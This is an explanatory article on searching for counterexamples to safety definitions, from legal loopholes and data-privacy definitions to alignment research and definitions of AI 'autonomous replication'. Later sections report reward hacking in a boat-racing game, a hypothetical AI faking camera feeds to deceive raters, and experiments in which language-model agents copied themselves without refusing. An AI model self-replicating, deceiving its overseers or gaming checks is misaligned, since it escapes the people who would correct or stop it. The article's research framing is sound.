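# Counterexample search as a way of testing safety definitions

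## What is a counterexample to a safety definition?

Counterexample search is a method for testing the definitions on which safety rules depend. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) attach duties, bans and permissions to defined terms, as do the safety frameworks in which AI companies set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Such terms include "autonomous replication" (an AI system making working copies of itself on other machines without human help), "meaningful human control" (a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons) and "deception". To test a definition, someone looks for a counterexample, which is a system that fits the wording but lacks the feature that matters, or has the feature but does not fit the wording. Philosophers have questioned definitions since Plato's dialogues, in which Socrates asks what piety is and finds fault with the answers. In law,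 the exercise also matters in practice, because people arrange their business around the wording.

### Wording, coverage and purpose

Suppose a rule lets a company run a powerful AI system only if the system is "interruptible", which it defines as having an off switch. A supplier installs a switch that isn't connected to anything. The system meets the definition and passes inspection, even though nobody can turn it off.

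The rule's wording, coverage and purpose are different things. The wording is the phrase "has an off switch". The coverage is the set of systems that fit the phrase, which includes the system with the dummy switch and excludes a system that has no switch but that operators can stop at any moment by typing a command. The purpose is that people should be able to stop the system. A counterexample is a real or possible case that meets either a definition's wording or its purpose, but not both. This rule has at least two, the dummy switch and the typed command.

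A definition is over-inclusive when it covers cases that its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive when it leaves out cases that its purpose gives reason to cover. One definition can easily be both. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Schauer (1991) gives the example of a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule, which prohibits a well-behaved guide dog but not a bear.

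Ordinary usage is the right test for some definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) separates descriptive definitions, which aim to fit the way people already use a word, from stipulative ones, which assign a meaning regardless of earlier usage. Explication, a term from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, falls between the two. The author keeps some central uses of a word and stipulates the rest, and the definition is judged by whether it serves its purpose. Legal definitions are mostly stipulations or explications. A legislature may give "interruptible" an odd meaning if that meaning works, so it is a weak objection that engineers use the word differently. The encyclopedia also distinguishes definitions that have no actual counterexamples from those that have no possible ones. A safety rule needs something close to the stricter test, because a supplier could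 later build a counterexample that doesn't exist yet.

A rule is judged by its purpose, so the same words can be sound for one purpose and faulty for another. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that bans "vehicles" from a park. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article by Winter and Bullock on why rules for new technologies go wrong, considers different purposes for the ban. If the purpose is to spare visitors diesel fumes, the ban is over-inclusive, because it also excludes vehicles that emit none. If the purpose is to stop loud music, it is under-inclusive, because people can carry speakers in by hand. Hart himself was interested in whether a bicycle counts as a vehicle, which is a problem of vagueness. A counterexample is a case that the wording decides wrongly, whereas a vague word leaves the case undecided.

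### Triggering terms and required terms

Who benefits from a counterexample depends on the term's legal effect. A triggering term, such as "high-risk system" in the European Union (EU) AI Act, imposes duties or a ban on whatever it covers. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how companies might get around that Act, notes that most of its rules apply only to two defined categories, AI systems and general-purpose AI models, so a product outside both escapes most of the law. A required term is one that a system must satisfy to be allowed, such as "interruptible" in the invented rule, or "meaningful human control".

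When a defined term triggers a rule, a regulated party can exploit an under-inclusive definition by staying outside its wording. Over-inclusion is the exploitable error when the term describes what the rule requires, because the party can then meet the wording without achieving its purpose. Both errors create a loophole, a gap between wording and purpose that someone can use while complying with the wording.

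*The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes two loopholes in triggering terms. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade its parties to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". It soon became clear that the Soviet Union planned to use a system that sent missiles onto an orbital path and brought them down before they had completed a circuit. Because an object is not in orbit until it has gone round once, the system complied with the treaty, and it could evade the American early-warning network. The Soviets did not agree to a ban that named "fractional orbital missiles" until 1979. In the second case, the US Congress put royalties on equipment that makes digital copies of music in 1992, but its definition of the recordings covered excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. Less than six years later, the Rio, an early MP3 player, escaped the law because it took its music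 from a hard drive. A federal appeals court held that the law did not cover the device, and acknowledged that its decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

The EU's AI Act may provide a real counterpart to the dummy switch as a counterexample to a required term. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that a deployer can meet the Act's robustness standards by showing that a system behaves consistently. But a system can be consistently wrong once the data it meets in use differ from its training data. Keeping it reliable requires mechanisms such as monitoring of incoming data and a way to roll back to an earlier version, and on this reading a deployer could comply without any of them. The argument rests on the text of the law, which a regulator or a court might read more strictly.

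The remaining two errors hurt the regulated party. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars. It defined an autonomous vehicle partly by its use of "artificial intelligence", which it defined as using computers to let a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". Commentators soon noticed that the definition covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature repealed the law and wrote another to avoid nearly banning new models.

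| Kind of term | Error | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering | Over-inclusive | Nevada's "autonomous vehicle" takes in cars with collision avoidance | Harmless products carry heavy duties; the legislature has to start again |
| Triggering | Under-inclusive | The Rio falls outside the 1992 music statute | The regulated party escapes, and the law soon covers almost nothing |
| Required | Over-inclusive | A switch connected to nothing counts as an off switch | An unsafe system runs with official approval |
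| Required | Under-inclusive | A system that operators stop by typed command has no switch | A safe design stays off the market, or its maker adds a useless switch |

Carmakers wrongly covered by a definition will complain immediately and publicly, but a company that has found a loophole has every reason to keep quiet. Errors in the second and third rows of the table will therefore tend to come to light late, which is much of the reason to search for them deliberately.

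Officials are also slower to close loopholes than to narrow rules that cover too much. Schauer remarks that someone who lets the guide dog into the restaurant seems to claim less authority than someone who stretches the sign to keep out a pig, though he grants that this depends on which kind of official mistake one thinks is worse. In two cases from *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, American courts eventually narrowed a computer-crime statute that, read literally, criminalized checking social media at work, but declined to widen the 1992 music statute. When a rule requires something instead of banning it, closing a loophole means narrowing a term rather than widening it. The difficulty is the same, because closing a loophole by interpretation always holds someone to more than the text demands. An inspector who reads "off switch" as "working off switch", for example, forbids something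 the wording allows.

Whether a term is triggering or required depends on how the rule uses it. For example, a data-protection rule may impose duties on decisions that a machine makes "without human involvement". That is a triggering term, and a firm can try to escape the duties by having a clerk approve whatever the machine proposes. If the rule instead required "human involvement", the same clerk would satisfy it in name only.

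### What lawyers ask of a definition, and why "AI" falls short

A legal definition must do more than avoid over- and under-inclusion. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) lists six requirements and gives a source for each. A definition must not be over-inclusive, because the EU's principle of proportionality forbids measures that go further than their objectives need. It must not be under-inclusive, or the regulation will not be effective. It must be precise, and people without expert knowledge should be able to understand it. These two requirements come from the EU's principle of legal certainty and from the American vagueness doctrine, under which a statute is invalid if people "must necessarily guess at its meaning". A definition should also be practicable, meaning that someone can decide a case with little effort from information normally at hand, and flexible enough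 to survive technical progress. Schuett bases these last two requirements on good legislative practice rather than higher law.

Schuett then tests existing definitions of "AI" against the list, including Marvin Minsky's "making machines do things that would require intelligence if done by men". Many are over-inclusive, since a program that plays board games achieves goals but needs no regulation. Some are also under-inclusive. If AI means a system that achieves its goals, a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians is not AI. The definitions are vague because they define "intelligence" with another disputed word, such as "goal". Schuett calls their understandability and practicability debatable. They pass only on flexibility, since some have lasted for decades. He doubts that any definition could do much better, because "AI" covers systems with very different risks.

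Schuett advises lawmakers to leave the word "AI" out of the scope of the law and define the sources of the risk instead: the technical approach (how people build the system), the application (what they use it for) and the capability (what it can do). A law might then apply to "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning", which means training on labelled examples. Schuett also responds to the objection that courts handle imprecise words all the time. He argues that some words are vaguer than others, that "AI" is among the vaguest, and that leaving the problem to judges only changes who has to solve it.

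The proposal improves precision but does less to prevent under-inclusion. Schuett finds that definitions based on approach, application or capability are each under-inclusive. Combining them makes this worse, because a system that fails any one condition is not covered. For example, the sample law would not apply if a police force bought a face recogniser that had been trained without labels. Legislators could list more approaches, but Schuett warns that a long list becomes over-inclusive again.

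O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, argues for the opposite default, in which regulators define AI broadly and narrow the scope only where enforcement, or a harm peculiar to complex systems, requires it. He acknowledges that broad definitions can cause problems. A New York City task force on automated decisions spent much of its eighteen months on the definition, after a city agency objected that the draft might cover formulas in spreadsheets. But he also gives a good counterexample to narrow definitions, a case that a law limited to complex AI would have missed. When exams were cancelled during the pandemic in 2020, British regulators used decades-old statistical methods to assign school grades, which led to the kind of bias and opacity people associate with advanced systems.

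EU lawmakers combined the two approaches. The Act keeps a single definition, under which an AI system is a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the legislature chose functional wording so that it would not have to update the text for every new design. A company's obligations, however, depend on the risk category of its system, as *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains, which is close to what Schuett wanted. The general definition still determines which systems the Act covers. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) cites a commentary that treats inference as the only characteristic separating AI systems from classical software, so the Act's scope depends heavily on what "infer" means.

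### Rules and standards

How much a counterexample matters also depends on whether the norm is a rule or a standard. A rule's content is fixed in advance, as when a police officer tickets anyone who drives above 55 miles per hour. A standard, such as "reasonable care" or an instruction to "ensure safe driving", gets most of its content when someone applies it to a case. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for the adjudicator afterwards. Many norms fall between the two. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, place "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" towards the standard end of the scale and a duty to follow a named testing protocol towards the rule end. Counterexample search is best suited to rules, because anyone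 can work out in advance what they cover. If the law had required "reasonable means of stopping the system", the inspector could have rejected the dummy switch immediately, but an honest supplier would have had to guess which means were reasonable.

### Faulty definitions and faulty systems

A counterexample to a definition exposes a mistake in the definition, though it is easy to confuse with a malfunction. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and rewarded it for points, assuming that points would go to a boat that raced well. The agent scored far higher by driving in tight circles and collecting the same bonuses over and over, while hitting other boats, sometimes catching fire and never finishing the course. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses the episode to introduce three terms from AI safety research: the ideal specification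 is what the designers want, the design specification is what they write down, and the revealed specification is what the finished system does in practice. The boat did what the design specification rewarded, but the researchers had chosen a reward that didn't match the ideal specification. A counterexample to a legal definition exposes the same kind of mismatch between what the drafters want and what they write down.

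A malfunction that makes a system unsafe is a counterexample to a safety definition only if the system still meets the definition. Suppose the invented rule now defines an interruptible system as one that halts within a second when someone presses the switch. If a relay burns out and the switch stops working, the definition correctly excludes the system, so the fault is a reason to repair the system rather than redraft the definition. Under the old wording, "has an off switch", the same fault would have produced a counterexample because the system would still have passed.

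A single case can therefore reveal a fault in both the system and the definition. Schuett's self-driving car that fails to recognize pedestrians is defective, and its makers should fix it. But if the law covers only systems that achieve their goals, this failure also excludes the car from the law, which is a fault in the definition.

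## How is a definition searched for counterexamples?

The search follows a short procedure, which can be applied to the second version of the invented rule. Under that version, a system is interruptible if it halts within a second of someone pressing its switch.

1. Write the definition as separate conditions. Here there are three: the system has a switch, pressing the switch halts it, and the halt comes within a second.
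2. State the purpose in words that the definition does not use, such as "people can stop the system before it does more harm".
3. For each condition, build the cheapest system that meets it or escapes it.
4. Check that the case fits the wording, defeats the purpose and would be worth someone's while.
5. Repair the wording.
6. Search again, starting with the old cases.

The second step is easy to skip. If the purpose is stated only as "systems should be interruptible", anything that fits the definition's wording also fits its purpose, so no counterexample is possible.

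In the third step, the searcher usually ends up with a degenerate system, a very simple or artificial one, such as the dummy switch, that meets or escapes the wording with the least effort. Degenerate systems are quick to invent and easy to reason about, and if the wording can be gamed by a trivial system, it can probably be gamed by subtler ones too. What the searcher should build depends on the term's legal effect. A system escapes a triggering term by failing any one of its conditions, so the searcher can target the weakest one. To abuse a required term, a system must meet every condition and still be useless.

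Suppose a system halts within a second of someone pressing the switch, then restarts itself a second later. It meets all three conditions, but nobody can keep it stopped. A supplier might well build it, because customers dislike interruptions. The obvious patch (a change to the wording that closes a known loophole) is to add "and stays halted until an operator restarts it". On the next round, the searcher proposes a system that hands its work to a second machine just before it halts. A patch that forbids any other machine to take over would rule out this system, but it would also make the opposite error of excluding a safe design, such as a hospital's patient monitors with a backup.

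In the fourth step, the regulated party is usually the one that stands to gain from a bad definition, though an official who wants to stretch the law can also gain. If the error hurts the regulated party instead, as in Nevada's driverless-car law, nobody has to exploit it, and the case only has to come up in ordinary business.

Searchers tend to reuse the same few moves:

- Push a quantity to zero or to an extreme, as the Soviet Union did with a missile that completed less than one orbit.
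- Add a human or a layer of software, such as a clerk who approves whatever the machine proposes.
- Split the activity among several parties, so that none of them does the regulated thing alone.
- Relabel the purpose, for example by selling police a face recognizer as a tool for sorting photographs.
- Reach the same effect by a means that the wording does not name, as the Rio did by taking its music from a hard drive.

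### Vacuous satisfaction

Pushing a quantity to zero produces a kind of failure that software engineers have studied closely. In formal verification, a program called a model checker tests whether a design satisfies a specification, which is a required property written in logic. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) give the example "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment" in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*. A system that never generates requests satisfies this specification vacuously, because only an unanswered request could violate it. The model checker reports a pass, and its users wrongly conclude that the design is correct.

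Beer and colleagues, who were the first to treat vacuity formally, reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously when engineers first ran them.

Engineers detect vacuity by changing part of the specification and running the check again. If a system that passes "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment" also passes with "a shutdown" in place of "an acknowledgment", the acknowledgment requirement did not affect the result. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* applies the same idea to a specification on its own, before there is any system to test. If someone can simplify the specification without changing its meaning, every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. A legal drafter can similarly strike out one condition at a time and check whether the definition still covers the same cases.

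Safety rules are often conditional in the same way. A company that monitors nothing can truthfully say that it reports every incident within a day of detecting it. The rule "the system halts whenever an operator presses the switch" holds for a system whose switch is in a locked cabinet. To repair such a rule, the drafter has to ensure that the condition sometimes arises, for example by requiring regular drills in which an operator presses the switch.

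*Bounded Loops* (2026) finds the same weakness in the software that runs AI agents. This software often treats a job as finished when a hand-written check passes, such as a set of tests on the agent's code. But a test command may report success, for example, because it found no tests to run. Model checkers can detect vacuity mostly automatically, but according to the paper nothing equivalent exists for these hand-written checks, so empty passes recur unnoticed.

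### A full sequence from data privacy

Researchers have searched for counterexamples to the definition of anonymous data in several rounds, each with quantitative results. Hospitals and statistical agencies want to publish records for research without revealing anything private about the people in them. Removing names isn't enough. In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues cite an estimate that gender, date of birth and five-digit zip code together uniquely identify 87% of Americans. Someone had used those three facts to match a public voter list to "anonymous" medical data and found the records of the governor of Massachusetts.

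The first formal definition was k-anonymity. It concerns quasi-identifiers, which are facts such as age and zip code that an outsider might already know. A table is k-anonymous if every record shares its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. Publishers achieve this by making these facts less precise, such as by changing "31" to "30 to 39". Anyone looking for a particular person then finds at least k matching records and has at most a 1 in k chance of picking the right one.

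Machanavajjhala and colleagues found a counterexample to k-anonymity using a small table of hospital patients. In this 4-anonymous table, one group consists of four people in their thirties from the same area, all of whom have cancer. Alice knows that her neighbor Bob is 31, lives in that area and went to the hospital. She can't tell which record is his, but she can conclude that he has cancer. The paper also shows that such cases aren't rare. If 60,000 records with three possible diagnoses, unrelated to age or address, were published in groups of five, about one group in 81 would share a single diagnosis by chance, exposing the diagnoses of about 740 people.

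Whether this counts as a counterexample depends on the definition's purpose. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, say that k-anonymity is designed to prevent anyone from matching people to records. Alice has not matched Bob to a record, so this is not a counterexample for that purpose, but it is one if the purpose is to keep his diagnosis private.

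The repair, called l-diversity, also requires each group to contain at least l "well-represented" diagnoses. In the simplest version, that means l different diagnoses. Bob's group has only one, so it fails the requirement.

*t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) then gave a counterexample to l-diversity, using a table of 10,000 people tested for a virus, of whom 1% are positive. If half of one group is positive, the group is as diverse as it can be with two possible results. But an outsider who knows that someone is in the group can raise their estimate of that person's chance of being positive from 1% to 50%. A group with 49 positives and one negative also has two different values, and there the estimate rises to 98%. This group scores the same on any measure of diversity as a group with one positive and 49 negatives, because diversity doesn't depend on which value is more common.

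They also found the opposite error. A group in which everyone is negative fails 2-diversity, although few people would mind others knowing that they tested negative, as 99% of the population does. Since every group needs at least one positive, a publisher could form at most 100 groups, which would remove much of the data's detail.

Their own definition, t-closeness, requires the distribution of results in each group to be within a distance t of the distribution in the whole table. For a test with two possible results, the distance is the difference between the group's share of positives and the whole table's. The table below applies the three definitions to groups of 50, with t set at 0.1 for illustration.

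| Positives in a group of 50 | Chance that a member is positive | 50-anonymous? | 2-diverse (two different values)? | Distance from the whole table | Within t = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | Yes | No | 0.99 | No |
| 49 | 98% | Yes | Yes | 0.97 | No |
| 25 | 50% | Yes | Yes | 0.49 | No |
| 1 | 2% | Yes | Yes | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0 | 0% | Yes | No | 0.01 | Yes |

The new definition gives the right answer in every row. For data such as salaries, Li and colleagues use a distance that also reflects how far apart the values are. Otherwise a group with salaries of $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000 would look varied, even though it reveals that everyone in it is badly paid. But t-closeness also hides real connections, such as those between age and illness, that researchers often want to find.

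All three definitions apply to one published table at a time, so a search for counterexamples can split the publishing among several parties. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, imagine two hospitals in the same city that each publish an anonymized table. An employer knows that a 28-year-old employee visited both. The employee's details match four records in one table and six in the other, but only one diagnosis, AIDS, appears in both sets, so the employer learns the diagnosis. When Ganta and colleagues tried the attack on two census databases, it worked against k-anonymity, l-diversity and t-closeness. They didn't call this a flaw in the definitions, whose designers had not meant them for data that several organizations publish independently, but the attack still exposes a patient who visited both hospitals.

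*Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a doctoral thesis, explains why a better test of the table could not have solved the problem, using an algorithm that defeats every such test. The algorithm starts with any three tables that pass. It publishes the first if a woman named Camille is in the data and has HIV, the second if she is in the data and does not have HIV, and the third if she is not in the data. Every possible output passes the test, but anyone who knows the algorithm learns Camille's status. Nobody would anonymize data this way, but the example proves that examining the table alone cannot establish whether publishing it reveals private information.

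Differential privacy therefore defines a property of the algorithm. The strictest version would require that changing one person's record never changes the output. That fails because someone could change all the records one at a time, so the output would have to be the same for every database and would tell researchers nothing. Differential privacy allows a small, measured change instead. Take any two databases, D₁ and D₂, that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs. An algorithm M is ε-differentially private if

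P(M(D₁) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D₂) is in S).

The smaller the number ε, the less any one record can affect what comes out.

*Lowering the cost of anonymization* illustrates this with a survey on whether people followed social-distancing rules. Each person secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and answer "yes" or "no" based on the second flip. Someone who broke the rules answers "no" 75% of the time, compared with 25% for someone who followed them. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. One answer can therefore multiply the odds that a person broke the rules by at most three. A suspicion of 50% can rise to 75%, and one of 1% can rise to just under 3%, compared with the 50% that l-diversity allowed. The bound holds even if the attacker already knows everyone else's record. If two organizations publish separately, the combined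 ε is at most the sum of their values.

The original definition, k-anonymity, depends only on the number of records in a group. Successive repairs made the definition depend also on the contents of those records, then on the rest of the table, and finally on the algorithm that produced the output. Each repair also made compliance harder to check. An inspector can verify k-anonymity by counting rows, but verifying differential privacy requires a proof about the algorithm.

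A law that required "a differentially private algorithm" without fixing ε could be defeated by pushing ε to an extreme, since any finite value would comply. With ε at 5, a suspicion of 10% can rise to 94%. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez argue that small values of ε ruin the data for many uses and large ones guarantee nothing meaningful, so someone still has to measure the risk in the published data. They prefer a reworded k-anonymity, under which an intruder who knows the published data, the method and any outside data set has at most a 1 in k chance of linking a record correctly. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists "privacy hazards" that arise when people put the mathematics into practice.

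The history also shows why the fourth step is to check whether anyone would have a reason to bring a case about. In *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, Cohen (2022) notes that privacy researchers had long known of contrived methods that satisfy k-anonymity and protect nobody. Many practitioners and policymakers were unmoved, and they dismissed successful attacks on real data by saying the publisher had anonymized it badly. So Cohen attacked a data set that Harvard and MIT had released from their online courses, which experts had made 5-anonymous to comply with a federal student-privacy law. Cohen used LinkedIn to identify three students and showed that thousands more were potentially vulnerable.

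Cohen also proved that outsiders can partly undo the blurring when a publisher blurs each record no more than necessary. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez reply that publishers very rarely use that method. Their reply doesn't apply to the three students, whom Cohen identified in a different way.

### Two uses in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, run similar searches on their own proposals. In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano describes alternating between thinking of a training method that might work and thinking of a plausible story in which it produces an AI system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He rules out a method if he finds one such story.

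Christiano begins with a system that predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan, and picks the plan whose predicted video people rate highest. This fails if the system finds a plan that takes control of the cameras and shows people false video that they like. A natural repair is to give the raters AI assistants that point out what they have missed. But if the system's model of the world is too complex for any assistant to explain, the tampering can still go unnoticed. The next repair is to search only for models of the world that people can understand. Christiano's counterexample is a system that predicts everything by simulating atoms, and whose model does not explicitly represent the things people care about.

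When he filled in the details, he found that the last story was impossible, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes itself. But a less extreme version remained possible, so he went back to repairing the method. Adding detail is the main way to find out whether a story about a future AI system makes sense, because such a story can always leave something out. A privacy researcher can settle whether a counterexample works by counting records.

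Christiano's stories also don't need anyone to profit from the failure, since it would come from training. They only need to be plausible. When the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how he decides that a story is good enough to make him start over, Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until proven otherwise. Critics object that real neural networks won't learn anything as tidy as a simulation of atoms. He replies that a method that fails on simple kinds of thinking is unlikely to work on complicated ones. He put the chance of finding a method he could not break at 25–50%, and thought that if every method failed, the stories together might show why the problem is hard.

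Daniel Filan's *Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods* is closer to the testing of a legal definition. These methods are meant to keep an AI system from changing the world more than its task requires, so "low impact" works like a required term. Filan collected more than a dozen situations and described what a low-impact system should do in each. In the simplest, a robot crossing a room should walk around a vase instead of knocking it over. Other cases catch methods that are too strict. A robot asked to make bread has to be allowed to grind the wheat, even though grinding can't be undone, and a robot folding laundry shouldn't stop its owner from eating sushi in the next room.

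The collection is most useful for checking repairs. Suppose a method penalizes any difference from what would have happened if the system had never acted. A robot tasked with rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt would then have a reason to put it back on the belt afterwards, because the vase would have fallen and broken without the robot. One repair is to compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on. The robot then leaves the rescued vase alone, but the repaired method fails another of Filan's cases. In that case, a system has almost finished building a nuclear power plant, which will soon start running and leak radiation unless the system adds the safety features. The plant would leak if the system did nothing from then on, so the method counts preventing the leak as an impact.

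Filan says the cases keep attention on the behavior people want rather than on which principle is most beautiful. They depend on someone knowing the right answer, and he expects that he got at least one wrong. In one case, a robot's choice of breakfast for a swing voter will decide an election. The researchers who proposed the case think the robot should cook what the voter likes best, but Filan isn't sure. The list did not quickly lead to a working measure. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) concluded that the leading methods still left fundamental problems unaddressed.

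### Playing the enforcer

In 2024 Neil Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist who had held a senior post at the US Federal Trade Commission, applied the method to California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care against "critical harms". Chilson's essay, *Red Teaming AI Legislation*, is named after red teaming, in which testers attack a system as a motivated adversary would. He had opposed the bill from the start and said so in the essay. He imagined officials trying to stretch the law, rather than a company trying to escape it as in most searches of this kind.

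In his main scenario, set in 2030, a security company sends out a faulty update that stops millions of Californian computers from starting. The damage comes to $400 million, and a woman suffers severe kidney damage when her dialysis machine fails. The company had checked the update with a small contractor's tool, which relied partly on a large AI model. An ambitious prosecutor pursues the model's developer, which is famous and rich. The bill set a threshold of $500 million for one type of critical harm, but it also covered other grave harms "of comparable severity", and the prosecutor argues that $400 million is comparable. The size of the loss then becomes evidence that the developer had not taken reasonable care.

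In Chilson's second scenario, which requires no accident, an official who wants to slow AI development opens an investigation into each safety plan a developer submits, and perhaps asks a court to halt work until the investigation ends. Chilson also suggested playing other roles, including a disgruntled employee, a competitor, and an auditor who wants to follow the letter of the law and keep a client happy.

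The $400 million case is a weaker counterexample than the half-positive group. "Comparable severity" is too vague to settle the case, and a court might reject the prosecutor's reading. The case also may not defeat the bill's purpose, since lawmakers who want to prevent disasters that cost $500 million have some reason to care about one that costs $400 million. The stronger part of the scenario is the model's small role, since it only failed to catch a mistake in someone else's code. Chilson concedes that the bill's final wording left room for a developer to escape blame.

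But he has a good answer to the point about courts. Most of the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection cases end in settlements, because companies often settle even when they think the law is on their side. An enforcer can therefore benefit from a doubtful reading of the law that no judge ever examines.

Chilson opposes the bill, and this affected which scenarios he chose. He worked through two in which officials go too far, but only suggested the one with the accommodating auditor, which would have exposed a weakness in the other direction. A supporter of the bill might have started with the auditor. His opposition doesn't make the scenarios wrong, since anyone can check them against the text.

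Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so no prosecutor ever tested the phrase. Chilson had ended his essay by announcing a program to red-team AI legislation. The 2025 study *Red Teaming AI Policy* looked for ways a company could get around the EU AI Act. It classified them as types of avoision, which means following the letter of a law while defeating its intent. Other researchers have begun using AI systems to search for counterexamples.

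## Which systems break the definitions of "autonomous replication"?

The easiest way to stop a harmful computer program is to switch off the machine it runs on. That fails if the program has working copies elsewhere, which is why companies and governments treat autonomous replication as a danger sign in AI systems. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that nobody can contain a spreading agent at a single point, because someone has to disable every copy. The term is meant to pick out AI systems that could get beyond the reach of the people who would stop them, though the definitions don't use those words.

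Meeting a definition of "autonomous replication" usually triggers a response, so people can exploit a definition that misses a dangerous system. Definitions that cover harmless systems also do damage, because each false alarm makes the next warning easier to dismiss.

### Three definitions

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University give the most literal definition in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They say an AI system self-replicates when it "autonomously creates a running, separated copy of itself" with the same functionality on a device it can access. By an AI system they mean a language model together with its scaffolding, the software that turns the model's text into actions on a computer. A full copy therefore includes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

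METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, asks for much more. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, define "autonomous replication and adaptation" by four abilities, and a system has the capability to the extent that it can do all of them by itself:

- make money, by freelance work or crime for instance
- turn money or other resources into computing power
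- install its own weights and scaffolding on new machines, and improve itself
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another

The definition does not require a system to steal its own weights from its developer, because METR wanted a threshold that would still be useful for assessing the risk if someone else leaked or stole the weights.

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, splits autonomous replication into parts that can be tested separately: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out of a controlled environment, replicating onto computing hardware, and persisting there for long periods. It has 20 families of tasks. The abstract on the institute's website gives 201, but the final digit looks like a stray footnote mark, since the results are out of 20. The abstract gives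 86 individual tasks, while AISI's announcement gives 65 in one place and 86 in another.

The best model in the RepliBench paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. This threshold is generous, because a model that succeeds on 7% of independent attempts would meet it. On the hardest versions of the tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet met it in 9 families. Models were good at renting computing power but struggled with identity checks and setting up agents that would keep running. UK AISI argues that a model that fails the component tasks probably can't replicate, but does not claim that a model that passes them all can.

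### The Fudan experiments

The Fudan group published its first results in December 2024 in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024). The group tested two systems, one built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They chose models with public weights because a copy that has to call a company's server isn't separate from the original, since the company can shut down both. They told each system to replicate itself "on the local device" and then left it alone. The Llama system succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen system in nine of ten.

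Neither system ever refused. In one failed trial, a system shut down its own language model because it suspected a conflict with the copy. The Llama system sometimes started a dummy server and treated it as the copy's language model, which is another form of the dummy switch. The researchers didn't count this as a success because they required a copy with a working model.

A single success is enough to support the claim that these systems can replicate. Ten trials give only a rough success rate, since five successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

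The March 2025 study covered 32 models, again with ten trials each, and 11 of them succeeded at least once. The best succeeded in 70% of its trials, and one with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 30%. This time each system had to request a new container (an isolated software environment that behaves like a separate computer) and set up the copy there. A trial succeeded if the copy's model and scaffolding were both running and the copy answered a greeting.

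Pan and colleagues defend each condition of the literal definition. The copy must be running, so moving files isn't enough. It must be separate, so that it survives if someone shuts down the original. It must have the same functionality, so that it can replicate in turn. Other laboratories' tests had asked agents to install simpler models, which couldn't do this. Pan and colleagues treat acquiring resources as a different ability and argue that a system may not need it, because people already give agents access to other machines for convenience, and an agent may find login details in files it reads.

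Critics soon objected that an ordinary computer virus with a language model packed inside it would also qualify, because it runs, copies itself without help, and leaves behind separate copies that work the same way. Pan and colleagues partly answer this objection in their commentary on the definition, which requires the AI system to work out the plan for copying itself. A virus follows a plan that a human programmer worked out. But the definition itself requires only that the system replicate "autonomously", which a virus does.

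A second complaint was that the systems copied themselves within one machine and that the researchers had done much of the work for them. In the first study, the system's folder already held the weights and the scripts that start the model. In the second, the researchers also supplied the credentials for the new container, which ran on the same physical server as the original, so unplugging that server would have stopped both. Pan and colleagues distinguish three levels of independence between copies (process, software and hardware), and their containers reach only the first two.

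The complaint is fair as a point about the definition, but the result still has some value. Copying itself to a second machine would not be much harder for a system that can already find its own parts, notice what is missing and get a copy running, provided that it had access to that machine. The group's first trials used two machines on a local network, and the copying worked. The researchers then moved to one isolated machine for safety. The experiments don't test whether a system can gain access that nobody has granted, pay for hardware or survive once people start looking for it.

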